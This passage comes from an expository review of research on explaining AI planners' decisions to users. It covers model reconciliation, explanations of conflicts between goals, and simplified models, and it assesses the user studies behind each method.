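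A majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But all of the robot's plans were workable, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have noticed a bad one. Chakraborti and colleagues also did not report how well people judged the same plans without an explanation.

The theory predicts that people ask for an explanation when they can see a better plan on their own map. In the published version of the study, Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants did not ask in about 40% of these cases, and that they did ask in about a third of the cases where the plan was already the best on their map. The researchers attribute the missing questions mainly to the limits of human reasoning, and the unnecessary ones partly to a scoring system that encouraged caution.

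The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing the plan that the commander expects. In the 2018 data, these plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plan. Explaining the robot's best plan took an average of 2.5 facts, which is usually less effort than carrying out a plan with about three times the cost.

### Text or pictures

The format of a correction may matter as much as its content. In *VizXP*, Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) compared text with a display that added diagrams of the plan's actions and of where everything was. They gave 200 people recruited online a parcel-delivery problem with a deliberate error in its description. Half did not know that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, and the other half had the wrong starting place for the parcel. Participants made a plan, received the correction, answered seven questions about it and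 then tried to repair their plan. The researchers analysed results from 169 people, excluding 30 who failed to make a valid first plan and one who failed the attention checks.

| | With diagrams (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
| Repaired the plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to repair it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

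People who saw the diagrams understood the corrections better, but they were not reliably better or faster at repairing their plans. Most of the benefit went to people with a computer science background, who scored 5.40 with diagrams and 4.34 without. Based on the published averages, everyone else scored about 5.40 with diagrams and 5.17 without, and about two-thirds repaired the plan in either case. The study is therefore poor evidence that diagrams help non-experts.

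### Adapting to the user's expertise

In both experiments, the researchers knew what the participants had wrong because they had set up the errors themselves. A real user's model is unknown and usually much simpler than the planner's. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the user's model as an abstraction, a copy of the planner's model with some kinds of fact removed. It arranges the possible abstractions in a lattice with the full model at the bottom. Each step up removes one fact, so a beginner's model is near the top.

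The user's foil helps the software locate the user's model in the lattice. A dispatcher who proposes sending T3 over the bridge presumably doesn't know about the weight limit. The proposal doesn't show whether they know the spoilage rule, because the direct road takes only 20 minutes. The software takes the most abstract models in which the foil still works and looks for the fewest facts that would rule out the foil in all of them. Those facts will also rule it out for a user who knows more.

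In one example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The operator may not know about several battery thresholds or the rover's storage limit, but the explanation only needs to include the requirement that the battery be charged above 75% for sampling.

The 2018 method assumes that the user's model is incomplete but otherwise correct, so it does not cover false beliefs, such as a dispatcher's belief that the weight limit applies only at weekends. It also assumes that people propose only foils that work in their own model. Someone who knows about the weight limit but forgets to apply it would get an explanation of something they already know.

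### When the user's model is unknown

If the system is unsure whether the user knows each of k facts, there are 2ᵏ possible user models. Sreedharan and colleagues look for one explanation that works for all of them by checking only the two extremes. In the most permissive model, every uncertain point makes the task easier, so if the plan π* is optimal there, no possible user can find a better one. In the strictest model, every uncertain point makes the task harder, so if π* works there, it works for every possible user. With sixteen possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for treating each model separately. The same technique can produce one explanation for a whole team.

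With the single explanation, users have to listen to facts they already know. The system can instead ask first, for example whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed, and say nothing more if the answer settles the matter. Asking doesn't always save effort, since in 19 of the 30 test problems the questions and facts together outnumbered the facts in the single explanation.

*On Model Reconciliation (2022)* develops this into a dialogue. The robot proposes a plan and an explanation, and the human replies that a correction doesn't fit, that the plan still fails, or that a shorter plan exists. The robot then revises its proposal. In the published algorithm, however, a program with its own formal model takes the human's place, and it can check a plan far more thoroughly than most people.

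In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) do without an explicit model of what the user believes. They instead train a simple model to predict which information would resolve the user's confusion. This risks making the explanations less faithful. Chakraborti and colleagues warn in their survey that such explanations may satisfy users without being true.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer from the user's question how the user's beliefs differ from the model used by the robot, an arm mounted on a wheelchair. If the user asks why it can't pour into a mug, the software checks whether the robot's model includes mugs, whether pouring is possible, whether the robot has located the mug, and whether some condition for pouring is unmet.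 The user can then correct the robot, for instance by telling it that the microwave is already open. The original method corrects only the user, even though the user may be right.

In simulated tests, the explanations were always correct when the robot had failed to locate an object, but only 79% were correct when a condition was unmet. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's model, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a small dictionary raised the 79% to 92%. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users. It also explains only single actions, not why a long plan is better than its alternatives.

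### Users who have the facts but can't do the reasoning

The main objection to model reconciliation is that correct facts do not close the inferential gap. The original definition assumes that the user can plan as well as the planner, and so will see that π* is best once the models agree. That assumption is reasonable with two stops, but not with ten. The problem may also have appeared in the VizXP study, where eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to repair their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors, but some of the eleven may have understood the correction without being able to work out what to do about it.

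Defenders of the method accept the point and have proposed several changes. One is to require only that the plan come within some margin, δ, of the best plan in the user's model. This is easy to add to the search, but a fixed margin doesn't reflect which alternatives a person will notice. With a margin of more than ten minutes, T1's trip over the bridge would count as needing no explanation, even for a dispatcher who can plainly see a shorter road. Another change is to compare π* with the few plans the user is most likely to think of. This is closer to how people judge plans, but someone has to predict what those plans are.

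In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues point to two further changes. The planner can explain the foil's failure in the simplest abstraction where the foil still fails, and it can name an intermediate goal that the foil can't reach. For T3, that goal would be getting the meat to the butcher unspoiled. Unlike a longer list of facts, both changes give the user less to work out.

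## Explaining why some goals cannot be met together

Even a user who knows every fact about a task may want more than any plan can deliver. For example, a parent may want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match in one evening. If dinner and the match overlap, no plan can include both, and the parent has to choose. Planning researchers call this oversubscription. It also arises when a delivery company runs short of fuel or a Mars rover of battery power.

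If the parent could say in advance what each goal was worth, the planner could find the most valuable combination. But people often can't value a goal until they know what they would have to give up for it. So in 2012 the planning researcher David Smith proposed that users settle their goals in rounds. In each round, the user picks some goals to insist on, the planner returns a sample plan, and the user revises the choice. To do this well, the user needs to know which goals clash. One alternative plan can't show this, so researchers compute goal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no possible plan can meet together.

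### Conflicts and corrections

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, start from a set, G, of all the goals the user would like to achieve. They define two kinds of subset:

- A goal conflict, C, is a set of goals that no single plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves any smaller selection from C.
- A correction set, R, is a set of goals to give up. Some plan achieves everything in G except R, and giving up only part of R would not be enough.

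In their example of the parent's evening, cooking and the match clash, but shopping fits with either, so the only conflict is {cooking, match}. Dropping either one of these resolves it, so the two corrections are {cooking} and {match}. If shopping is worth 1 to the parent, cooking 2 and the match 3, then dropping the match leaves goals worth 3 and dropping cooking leaves goals worth 4. The best choice is therefore the match plus shopping.

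Each collection determines the other through hitting sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if every one of its members is needed. The corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, because the user has to remove at least one goal from every conflict before a plan can exist. The conflicts are also the minimal hitting sets of the corrections.

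This is trivial with one conflict but not with three. Suppose the parent also wants to visit a grandmother. The visit clashes with the match, and there isn't enough time for shopping, cooking and the visit together. The conflicts are now {cooking, match}, {visit, match} and {shopping, cooking, visit}. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) has a four-goal example with the same pattern. The table gives the four corrections, with the visit worth 3.

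| Give up | Keep | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Match and shopping | Cooking and visit | 5 |
| Match and cooking | Shopping and visit | 4 |
| Match and visit | Shopping and cooking | 3 |
| Cooking and visit | Shopping and match | 4 |

The best choice now leaves out the match, even though no other goal is worth more. A parent who started by insisting on the match could not reach a total value above 4.

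### Finding all the conflicts

One way to find conflicts is to test combinations of goals with a planner. Eifler's software can start with all the goals and remove them one at a time. It skips many tests because any part of an achievable combination is also achievable. For the original three goals, it would test all three together (impossible), shopping with cooking (possible), shopping with the match (possible) and cooking with the match (impossible). Each goal is possible alone because it belongs to a combination that worked. Four tests therefore show which of the eight combinations are possible and that cooking conflicts with the match.

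The other way is to run a single search through every situation the planner can reach within its budget of time or fuel, recording which goals hold in each. The goals left out of each of the largest combinations form one correction. The software then derives the conflicts as hitting sets, which are sets of goals that include at least one goal from every correction. In Eifler's tests, the first method tended to do better with up to about 15 goals and the second with more.

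### Questions about a missing goal

The original version of this approach answered only "why not" questions. Fouilhé and colleagues added others after interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Let T be the goals that the current plan achieves, F the goals that it doesn't, and Q the goals in F that the user asks about. "Why not Q?", "What if I insist on Q?" and "Can I have Q?" all use the same formal answer:

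A(Q) = min { C \ Q : C is a conflict and C ⊆ T ∪ Q }

The software takes the conflicts that involve only Q and goals already in the plan, then removes Q from each. The "min" discards any set that contains another set in the list. The user has to give up at least one goal from every set that remains. "How can I have Q?" uses the corrections instead:

H(Q) = min { R \ F : R is a correction and R ∩ Q = ∅ }

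Here the user picks one set and gives up every goal in it. Suppose the current plan covers cooking and the visit, and the parent asks about each goal it leaves out.

| Question | About shopping | About the match |
|---|---|---|
| Why not? | {cooking, visit}: shopping doesn't fit with both | {cooking}, {visit}: the match clashes with each |
| What if I insist? | You lose cooking or the visit | You lose cooking and the visit |
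| Can I have it as well? | No | No |
| How can I have it? | {cooking}, {visit}: drop either one | {cooking, visit}: drop both |

The list "{cooking}, {visit}" appears twice with opposite meanings. As an answer to "Why not the match?", it means that the user must drop both goals, but as an answer to "How can I go shopping?", it means that dropping either one is enough. Non-experts can't be expected to keep track of this difference, so the wording has to make the "and" or "or" explicit. In an early trial by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reported in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (2021), three participants were unsure whether adding a goal ruled out one of the others or all of them.

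If A(Q) contains no sets, the user can have Q without giving up anything. This can happen because the planner aims only for the goals the user insisted on, so a goal may be missing just because nobody asked for it. If A(Q) contains the empty set, Q is impossible whatever the user gives up. The answer to "Can I?" is yes only when A(Q) contains no sets, because Fouilhé and colleagues assume that people asking this want to keep everything they already have.

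Sometimes no plan can meet all the goals the user insists on. The software then answers "Why is there no plan?" by listing the conflicts among those goals, and "How can I get one?" by listing the corrections that would resolve them.

### Do these answers help people choose?

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested the "why not" and "why is there no plan" answers on three tasks: a family afternoon with fixed appointment times, a delivery problem with limited fuel, and a Mars mission with limited time and resources. They kept data from 100 people on each task, half with explanations and half without. Many people did more than one task, so there were 195 participants.

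Every goal was worth a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find the most valuable combination. They earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 based on their best score. Neither the planner nor the explanations used the points, so participants had to work out the trade-offs themselves. The main measure was the best score each person had reached so far. The table gives the p-values for the difference in average score between the two groups.

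| Task | Conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delivery | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The group with explanations averaged higher scores throughout all three tasks, but on the rover task the difference could easily be due to chance. Eifler and colleagues plotted the scores without giving standardised effect sizes, so the experiment is better evidence that explanations helped on the other two tasks than of how much they helped.

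The benefit of explanations was weakest on the rover task, which had the most conflicts, and this is discouraging for using them on harder missions. Both groups in the 2021 trial reached only about 80% of the maximum on that task, so they still had room to improve. Inexperience may be part of the reason, since among participants who received explanations, those who had used the software before did better on the rover task than newcomers. But even among returning participants, explanations made no significant difference.

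Eifler and colleagues' selection of participants may also have made the explanations look more helpful than they were. They excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions, which was about a quarter of that group's first-time users. If those people were less motivated than average, excluding them would have raised the group's score, and the other group had no equivalent criterion for exclusion.

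Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness on every task, including the one where the explanations had no clear effect on scores. In Eifler's fuller analysis, people who received explanations were not reliably more confident about which goals could be met together. High helpfulness ratings are therefore poor evidence that users have understood the trade-offs.

Eifler and colleagues also asked the participants who got no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers concerned clashes between goals, which suggests that people find this kind of explanation natural. Another 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came, and a list of conflicts doesn't answer those questions.

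### How the number of conflicts grows

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Because no conflict can contain another, the maximum is the number of ways to choose half the goals (rounded down), which is 92,378 for 19 goals. Real tasks usually have far fewer conflicts, but still too many to read through comfortably.

| Task | Goals | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Family day, practice task (2026) | 8 | 2 |
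| Family afternoon (2022) | 13 | 25 |
| Mars rover (2022) | 14 | 102 |
| Delivery (2022) | 15 | 37 |
| Family day, main task (2026) | 19 | 224 |

Fouilhé and colleagues used the 19-goal task to compare a language-model interface with fixed templates. The task had 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The best combination left out six goals, including a drink with friends, which was among the most valuable goals on the list. Only 19 of the 131 participants found it in 15 minutes, although all of them could ask for explanations.

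The rover task has more conflicts than the delivery task despite having fewer goals, so the number of conflicts also depends on the constraints. If the budget is so small that each goal is impossible by itself, there is just one conflict per goal, and if the budget is large enough, there are none. For many tasks, the number of conflicts peaks between these extremes, where the user has the most real choices to make.

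Eifler counted the conflicts between goals in standard planning problems, using budgets of a quarter, a half and three-quarters of what was needed to achieve every goal. Half of the problems that the software could solve at all three budgets had fewer than seven conflicts, but one problem, in which a robot carries balls from one room to another, had 74,613. That is exactly the number of ways to choose six balls from 22, so the whole list could almost certainly be replaced by one sentence saying that the robot can move at most five of the 22 balls.

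Computing the conflicts can also take too long. With 30 minutes per problem, Eifler's best method found every conflict in 1,119 of 1,443 problems at the smallest budget and 719 at the largest. The software can compute the conflicts before the user arrives and then answer instantly, but only if the goals are known in advance. If the user adds a goal midway, the software can treat the goals in the question as compulsory and look for conflicts among the rest.

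When a full search is not feasible, each way of approximating it makes the explanation less faithful in a different way. If the software stops after finding only some of the conflicts, users may resolve all of those and still have no plan. If it stops searching for achievable combinations of goals too early, it may tell users to give up goals they could have kept. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (2024), consider only plans close to those of a learned policy. Users should then be told that "You can't do both" means only that no plan close to the usual one does both.

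### Choosing which conflict to show

The formula for A(Q) already leaves out conflicts unrelated to the current plan or the question. If the list is still too long, the simplest rule is to show the conflict with the fewest goals. This is easy to read, but the shortest conflict may not be the one the user cares about. A ranking of the goals would help, but users in this situation are still working theirs out. Eifler suggests favouring conflicts that share something with the question. Someone who asks about an X-ray image of a crater probably wants to hear about other X-ray images, or other work at that crater, before a conflict over a road on the far side of the map.

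Fouilhé and colleagues argue that a single set is enough to answer any question. This is true of corrections, since a user who gives up everything in one correction will get a plan, but it is risky with conflicts. If the parent asks "Why not the match?" and hears only about cooking, they may cancel dinner and then discover that the visit clashes as well. It is safer to give one conflict as the reason, mention that there are others, and offer a correction that resolves them all. The user should also be able to see other corrections, because the software has no information about which goals matter most to them.

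Showing everything in a different format has not solved the problem so far. Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), replaced the list with a chart showing how many conflicts each goal and each pair of goals appears in. They compared three versions of the software, with 30 people each, on tasks like those in the 2022 experiment. People with the chart scored no better than people with the list. The tasks may have been too small for a chart to be useful, and some participants may not have understood it.

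The third version had no sample plans. It used the known conflicts to check whether the chosen goals could be met together, which took a few seconds instead of an average of 25. Its users did significantly worse on one of the three tasks and about the same on the others. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from either the chart or the sample plans.

### Why the goals clash

From a conflict, the parent can see that cooking and the match don't fit together, but not what prevents it. One participant in the 2021 trial asked, "why are so many goals incompatible with taking grandma shopping?" Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank (2022) answer such questions with the smallest change to a limit that would remove the conflict, such as a deadline one hour later. In Eifler's rover example, one more unit of battery power would let the rover both photograph an area of ice and take an X-ray image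 of a rock.

This gives the user a choice besides dropping a goal. The parent might ask for a later dinner, and the mission team might spend longer recharging the rover. But someone has to specify which limits could realistically change and by how much, and the software has to work out the conflicts again for each change. There may also be several smallest changes, such as more battery power or a longer period for sending data, and the user has to decide which is worth making.

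## Simplifying the explanation when the task is too complex to follow

Planning software's answers get longer as tasks get harder. Comparing two ten-stop plans can mean reading dozens of steps, and a mission team may face a hundred goal conflicts. One solution is to explain a simpler version of the task that includes only what the user's question depends on.

Sreedharan and colleagues developed a general method of this kind. In their example, a user asks a household robot to bake a cake, and the robot replies that it can't. Its planner reached that conclusion from a model that includes the limits on the robot's movements and the chance that it makes a mistake, which is far too much for the user to check. But the robot can't make batter because it has no whisk, so a good explanation would include little else.

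The software's answer has three parts: a claim about what is possible, a simplified model in which that claim holds, and an example that illustrates it.

### From a question to a claim

The claim, or explanatory criterion, is a limit on how well any policy could do. There are three kinds:

- No policy costs less than a certain amount. This answers "Why can't the delivery take half an hour?"
- No policy has any chance of reaching the goal. This answers "Why can't T3 do the job?"
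- No policy reaches the goal with more than a certain probability. This answers "Why can't you be 95% sure of delivering everything today?"

If the user suggests an alternative, the software uses the cost or success rate of its own policy as the limit and shows that the alternative does no better. This works only if the planner has found the best policy, which Sreedharan and colleagues assume.

To narrow the inferential gap, the software searches for a simplification, T, of the planner's model, M. The claim κ must still hold in the simplified model, T(M), and the time the user needs to check it there, Compᴴ(T(M), κ), should be as short as possible.

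### Four ways to simplify a model

| Simplification | What the software does | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping facts | Deletes a fact wherever it occurs in the model | The limits on the robot's movements disappear |
| Ignoring chance | Turns each possible outcome into a separate action that always succeeds | Mixing always makes batter |
| Using a subgoal | Replaces the goal with something that every successful plan must achieve on the way | "Make batter" replaces "bake a cake" |
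| Pruning actions | Removes actions that can never become possible | The industrial mixer goes, because the robot isn't in a factory |

Dropping a fact can also merge outcomes. Suppose mixing produces plain batter half the time, bubbly batter a quarter of the time and no batter otherwise. Without the fact about bubbles, mixing produces batter three-quarters of the time. If the merged outcomes have different costs, the software keeps the lowest. In *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati use the same kind of abstraction to represent what a less expert user knows.

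None of the four simplifications makes the task harder, so they never raise the cost of the best policy or lower its chance of success. If the robot can't make a cake in the simplified kitchen, it can't make one in the real kitchen either.

The same reasoning works for the delivery task. To explain why T3 can't do the job, the software can replace the full goal with getting the meat to the butcher unspoiled. It can then leave out the cereals, the driver and the loading times. The simplified explanation has two parts: T3 is too heavy for the bridge, and the other road takes 25 minutes, four minutes longer than the meat lasts.

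Even with a small model, the user still has some reasoning to do, so the software adds what Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanatory witness. This could be a proof, an example, or a changed version of the task in which the claim no longer holds. They mainly use an example run. In the kitchen example, the run shows the robot trying to make batter and getting stuck at the mixing step. An example run is easy to follow, but it doesn't prove that every attempt would fail, so a user who reads only the run has to take that on trust.

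### What the search costs

The simplest search tries every combination of simplifications. The number of combinations grows exponentially, and the software has to solve a planning problem for each one. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use a quicker search:

1. Start with a model that contains only the facts in the goal.
2. Add other facts back, trying small sets before larger ones, until the claim holds.
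3. Among the successful models with the fewest facts, choose the one that an automated solver can check fastest.
4. Try ignoring chance, then using a subgoal, then pruning actions, and keep each change only if the claim still holds.

The table shows averages for four sets of standard planning problems.

| Problems | Size of description, before and after | Solver time, before and after | Time to find the simpler model |
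|---|---|---|---|
| Zenotravel (air travel) | 81 → 26 | 534 → 1.3 seconds | 11,357 seconds |
| Elevators | 75 → 8 | 58 → 1.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Bottleneck | 145 → 116 | 60 → 1.6 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Drive | 422 → 51 | 0.06 → 0.13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

The search took over three hours on the Zenotravel problems, which is too long for a user waiting for an answer. The Bottleneck results also show that solver time is a poor guide to what people find easy. The solver became almost forty times faster, but the description shrank by only a fifth, which a reader would hardly notice.

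For questions about cost, Sreedharan and colleagues asked only why the task couldn't cost less than 5. The software can leave out less when the question is harder, with the user's alternative closer to the real plan. It can ignore loading and unloading when showing that T2 can't finish in ten minutes, because the driving alone takes 25, but it has to keep nearly everything to show that T2 can't finish in 31 minutes.

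### When simplifying becomes lying

Without some restriction, the software could invent any model that happened to give the right answer. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations would then be lies. They considered requiring the simplified model to keep the original states or actions, but this would rule out translating the model into the user's vocabulary. Their rule is instead that the simplified model must not support any claim that is false in the original:

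for every criterion κ, if κ holds in T(M), then κ holds in M.

They call a simplification "universally sound" if it satisfies this condition. They also require the software to tell users that the model is simplified and, where possible, how it differs from the original.

The rule's criteria cover only claims about what can't be done, or can't be done more cheaply or reliably, but users also draw conclusions about what can be done. Suppose the dispatcher asks why T1 can't go by the grocer. The answer depends on the spoilage limit but not on the weight limit, so the software drops the weight limit. In the simplified model, T3 can cross the bridge. The explanation follows the rule, but a dispatcher who takes it literally may send T3 that way tomorrow. Similarly, ignoring chance makes a bridge that is open nine days in ten seem always open.

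Sreedharan and colleagues reasonably defend their rule on the grounds that it never discourages users from asking about something the system might be able to do. A dispatcher who wrongly thinks that T3 can cross will suggest it, and the software can then show the weight limit. A dispatcher who wrongly thinks that T3 can't cross would never ask. But this defence assumes that users consult the planner before they act. Sreedharan and colleagues also say that the rule prevents unwarranted trust, but this is doubtful because a user who thinks the task is easier than it is will expect too much of the system.

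The rule also doesn't require the reason to be true. If the software invented a model in which T3 can't deliver because its engine has broken down, that model could satisfy the rule, since it's correct that T3 can't deliver. The four simplifications can't produce such a model because they only remove or loosen things that are already there. A new kind of simplification might, so anyone who adds one needs to check the reasons separately.

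### An experiment with 180 readers

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 180 people recruited online. Participants read a dialogue in which a traveller asks why a journey can't take less than an hour. The full model has eleven actions, four with uncertain results, and ends with the traveller boarding a flight. The fully simplified version keeps six facts and stops at the airport terminal.

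Thirty people read each of six versions, which either used all the simplifications, left one out, or used none. They then chose from five ways to speed up the journey, and either of two choices counted as correct. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions. The average times cover only people who answered correctly.

| Version | Characters | People kept | Correct | Satisfied | Average time |
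|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully simplified | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 85% | 238 seconds |
| Chance left in | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 81% | 281 seconds |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 81% | 370 seconds |
| No subgoal | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 67% | 249 seconds |
| Extra facts left in | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 67% | 300 seconds |
| Not simplified | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 90% | 394 seconds |

People who read the fully simplified version were over two and a half minutes faster than those who read the full one (p = 0.0004), and more of them completed the task properly. But they were not more accurate, since among participants kept in the analysis, 81% answered correctly with the fully simplified version and 86% with the full one. The difference in satisfaction is also too small to mean much, because only four people in one group and two in the other were dissatisfied.

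Some of the time saved was reading time, because the full version has about 3,100 more characters, which take an average adult roughly two minutes to read. But length doesn't explain all the time saved. People took longer over the version with irrelevant actions than over the much longer version with extra facts.

The version with irrelevant actions and the version with no subgoal describe the same model, but the example run in the second continues until the traveller boards the flight. Accuracy was 89% with the shorter run and 71% with the longer one. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning over more steps. If they are right, long plans lead people to wrong conclusions, while irrelevant actions mostly slow them down. The groups are too small to settle this, and a journey with eleven actions is much simpler than an expert-level mission. Sreedharan and colleagues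 didn't report whether the simplified versions made anyone too optimistic about what was possible.

### Removing details to find a cause

Simplification can also show why one plan costs more than another. Sreedharan and colleagues keep the details that an answer needs and discard the rest. Krarup and colleagues' 2024 method for comparing plans instead removes details to close the gap in cost, and those removed details are the explanation. The method uses a breadth-first search, which tries small changes to the model before larger ones.

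Many removals can close the same gap, so in their 2026 user study Krarup and colleagues define two measures for comparing them. Let π be the original plan and πᶜ the plan that satisfies the user's constraint. After the software removes a detail α, the corresponding plans are π_α and πᶜ_α. D is the difference in cost between two plans, and M(π) is the cost of the original plan.

Convergence = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

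Perturbation = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

Convergence is the share of the gap that disappears. Perturbation is the change in the original plan's cost, as a share of that cost. A good explanation has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0.

For T2's 32-minute plan and T1's 42-minute one, the measures come out as follows.

| Detail removed | Best plan | Best plan with T1 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
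| Spoilage limit | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Driving time from depot to butcher | 22 minutes | 22 minutes | 1 | 0.31 |
| Weight limit | 32 minutes | 42 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Without the spoilage limit, T1 can follow T2's route and the ten-minute gap disappears. It also disappears if the drive over the bridge to the butcher takes no time, but then both trucks should go that way, so the task has changed too much to explain the original choice. Removing the weight limit makes no difference because T1 and T2 are both light enough to cross.

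The measures work less well when the user's alternative is impossible. In that case, Krarup and colleagues treat the gap as the cost of the original plan plus a large penalty. If the software removes the weight limit, T3 can make the deliveries over the bridge in 42 minutes, still ten minutes longer than T2. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, convergence is 1 − 10/1,032, or about 0.99. The weight limit looks like an almost complete explanation only because the penalty is so large.

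### How people explain the same gaps

Krarup and colleagues studied whether people explain differences between plans in this way. Twenty participants each answered two questions, such as why using T1 takes longer, about each of four small tasks. Of their 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed.

The researchers then looked for details in each explanation that they could remove from the planning model. They found 265 such details, and 94% of the explanations (151) contained at least one.

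| Effect of removing the detail | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gap and leaves the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 | 48% |
| Closes the gap but changes the original plan's cost | 32 | 12% |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 | 22% |
| Has no effect on the gap | 48 | 18% |

The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any reason for a delay mentions a condition or a duration, and the researchers counted those as removable details even in explanations that only described the plans. The more informative results are that 60% of the details closed the gap completely when removed, and that 80% of those left the original plan's cost unchanged. The 80% may be a little high because it includes sixteen mentions of T1's longer travel time, and removing all the driving time would cut T2's plan from 32 minutes to 7.

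People did not reliably give a single cause. Of the 151 explanations, 71 contained one removable detail and 80 contained two or more. Krarup and colleagues still recommend explanations that are minimal and close the whole gap, though their participants often gave other kinds. When explaining why T3 couldn't do the job, sixteen participants mentioned its weight, which is only a partial cause by this measure, and ten mentioned the spoilage limit. Naming the weight is understandable, since it is what rules out the direct road.

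The 18% of details that had no effect show that people also give wrong causes, which is a reason not to copy human explanations too closely. The study covered only how people write explanations, not how well anyone understands them. Krarup and colleagues used its findings in their 2026 companion paper to find suitable details more efficiently.

### Telling novices what each step is for

A user who follows a plan one step at a time may not need a simplified model of the whole task. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) added the purpose of each step to a planner's advice. They tested this on 105 people playing a game in which a chef must prepare several meals on time.

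One group saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato". Another group also saw the subgoal, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal". A third group saw an explanation based on causal links, which listed every meal the chopped tomato could be used for. In half of the groups that received advice, about 15% of the recommendations were bad.

People accepted good recommendations at similarly high rates with all three kinds of advice. Those who saw subgoals rejected more bad recommendations, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games. In a final game without advice, they also finished with less delay than people who had received flawed advice with no explanation. They seem to have learned something about the task, which matters if the planner may become unavailable.

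The design favoured subgoals, however. Das and colleagues created the bad advice by substituting an action from a different, later meal, so naming the meal exposed the mistake. It would not have exposed an inefficient step towards the right meal. Each group also had only fifteen people, and the researchers defined the subgoals in advance. The subgoals of a long rescue mission may not be as obvious as meals.

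### How much detail to keep

Designers also have to choose how much of the reasoning to include. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, studied this with a program that draws conclusions such as "this vessel is fishing illegally". It produces proofs rather than plans, but both are chains of steps that are too long for most readers. They shortened the proofs by removing three kinds of material:

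- repeated facts and trivial logical steps
- the rules that connect evidence to conclusions
- background knowledge

In one study, 123 members of the public compared pairs of explanations, one more detailed than the other, and the ratings of 111 were analysed. People generally preferred more detail, but not the most detailed version. About 65% found nothing new in the repeated facts and trivial steps. They also disliked being told the obvious, for example that 35 degrees is more than 25. They wanted the connecting rules that had been left out, such as why certain conditions cause fog. Five defence experts responded similarly, and one pointed out that the legal definition of illegal fishing doesn't require any fish.

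For a delivery plan, this suggests keeping "unrefrigerated meat spoils after 21 minutes" and leaving out the sum that shows 25 is more than 21. But Blom and colleagues measured which explanations people liked, not whether those explanations led them to better decisions.

Two other studies separate the number of reasons in an explanation, called completeness, from the detail in each reason, called soundness. This use of "soundness" is unrelated to the rule about false claims. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied people using a program that recommends songs. People understood the program best when explanations gave many reasons in full detail, and completeness mattered more than soundness. Explanations with too few reasons left people with a flawed understanding of how the program worked. The study was too small for statistical tests.

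Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, made a similar comparison for underwater vehicles. Participants watched videos in which an operator asked questions such as "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?" The answer gave several brief reasons, several detailed reasons, or one detailed reason. One brief reason was that the vehicle was getting a GPS fix. The detailed version added that it was doing so before a survey to improve the data.

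| Explanation | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 | 72% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 | 68% |

Several brief reasons led to significantly higher ratings of understanding than either alternative, but the differences in trust could be due to chance. Both studies therefore favour giving several reasons, but they disagree about how detailed the reasons should be. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest this is because their 21 participants worked with underwater vehicles and already knew much of what a more detailed explanation would have included. Non-experts might need the detail, as users of the song program apparently did.

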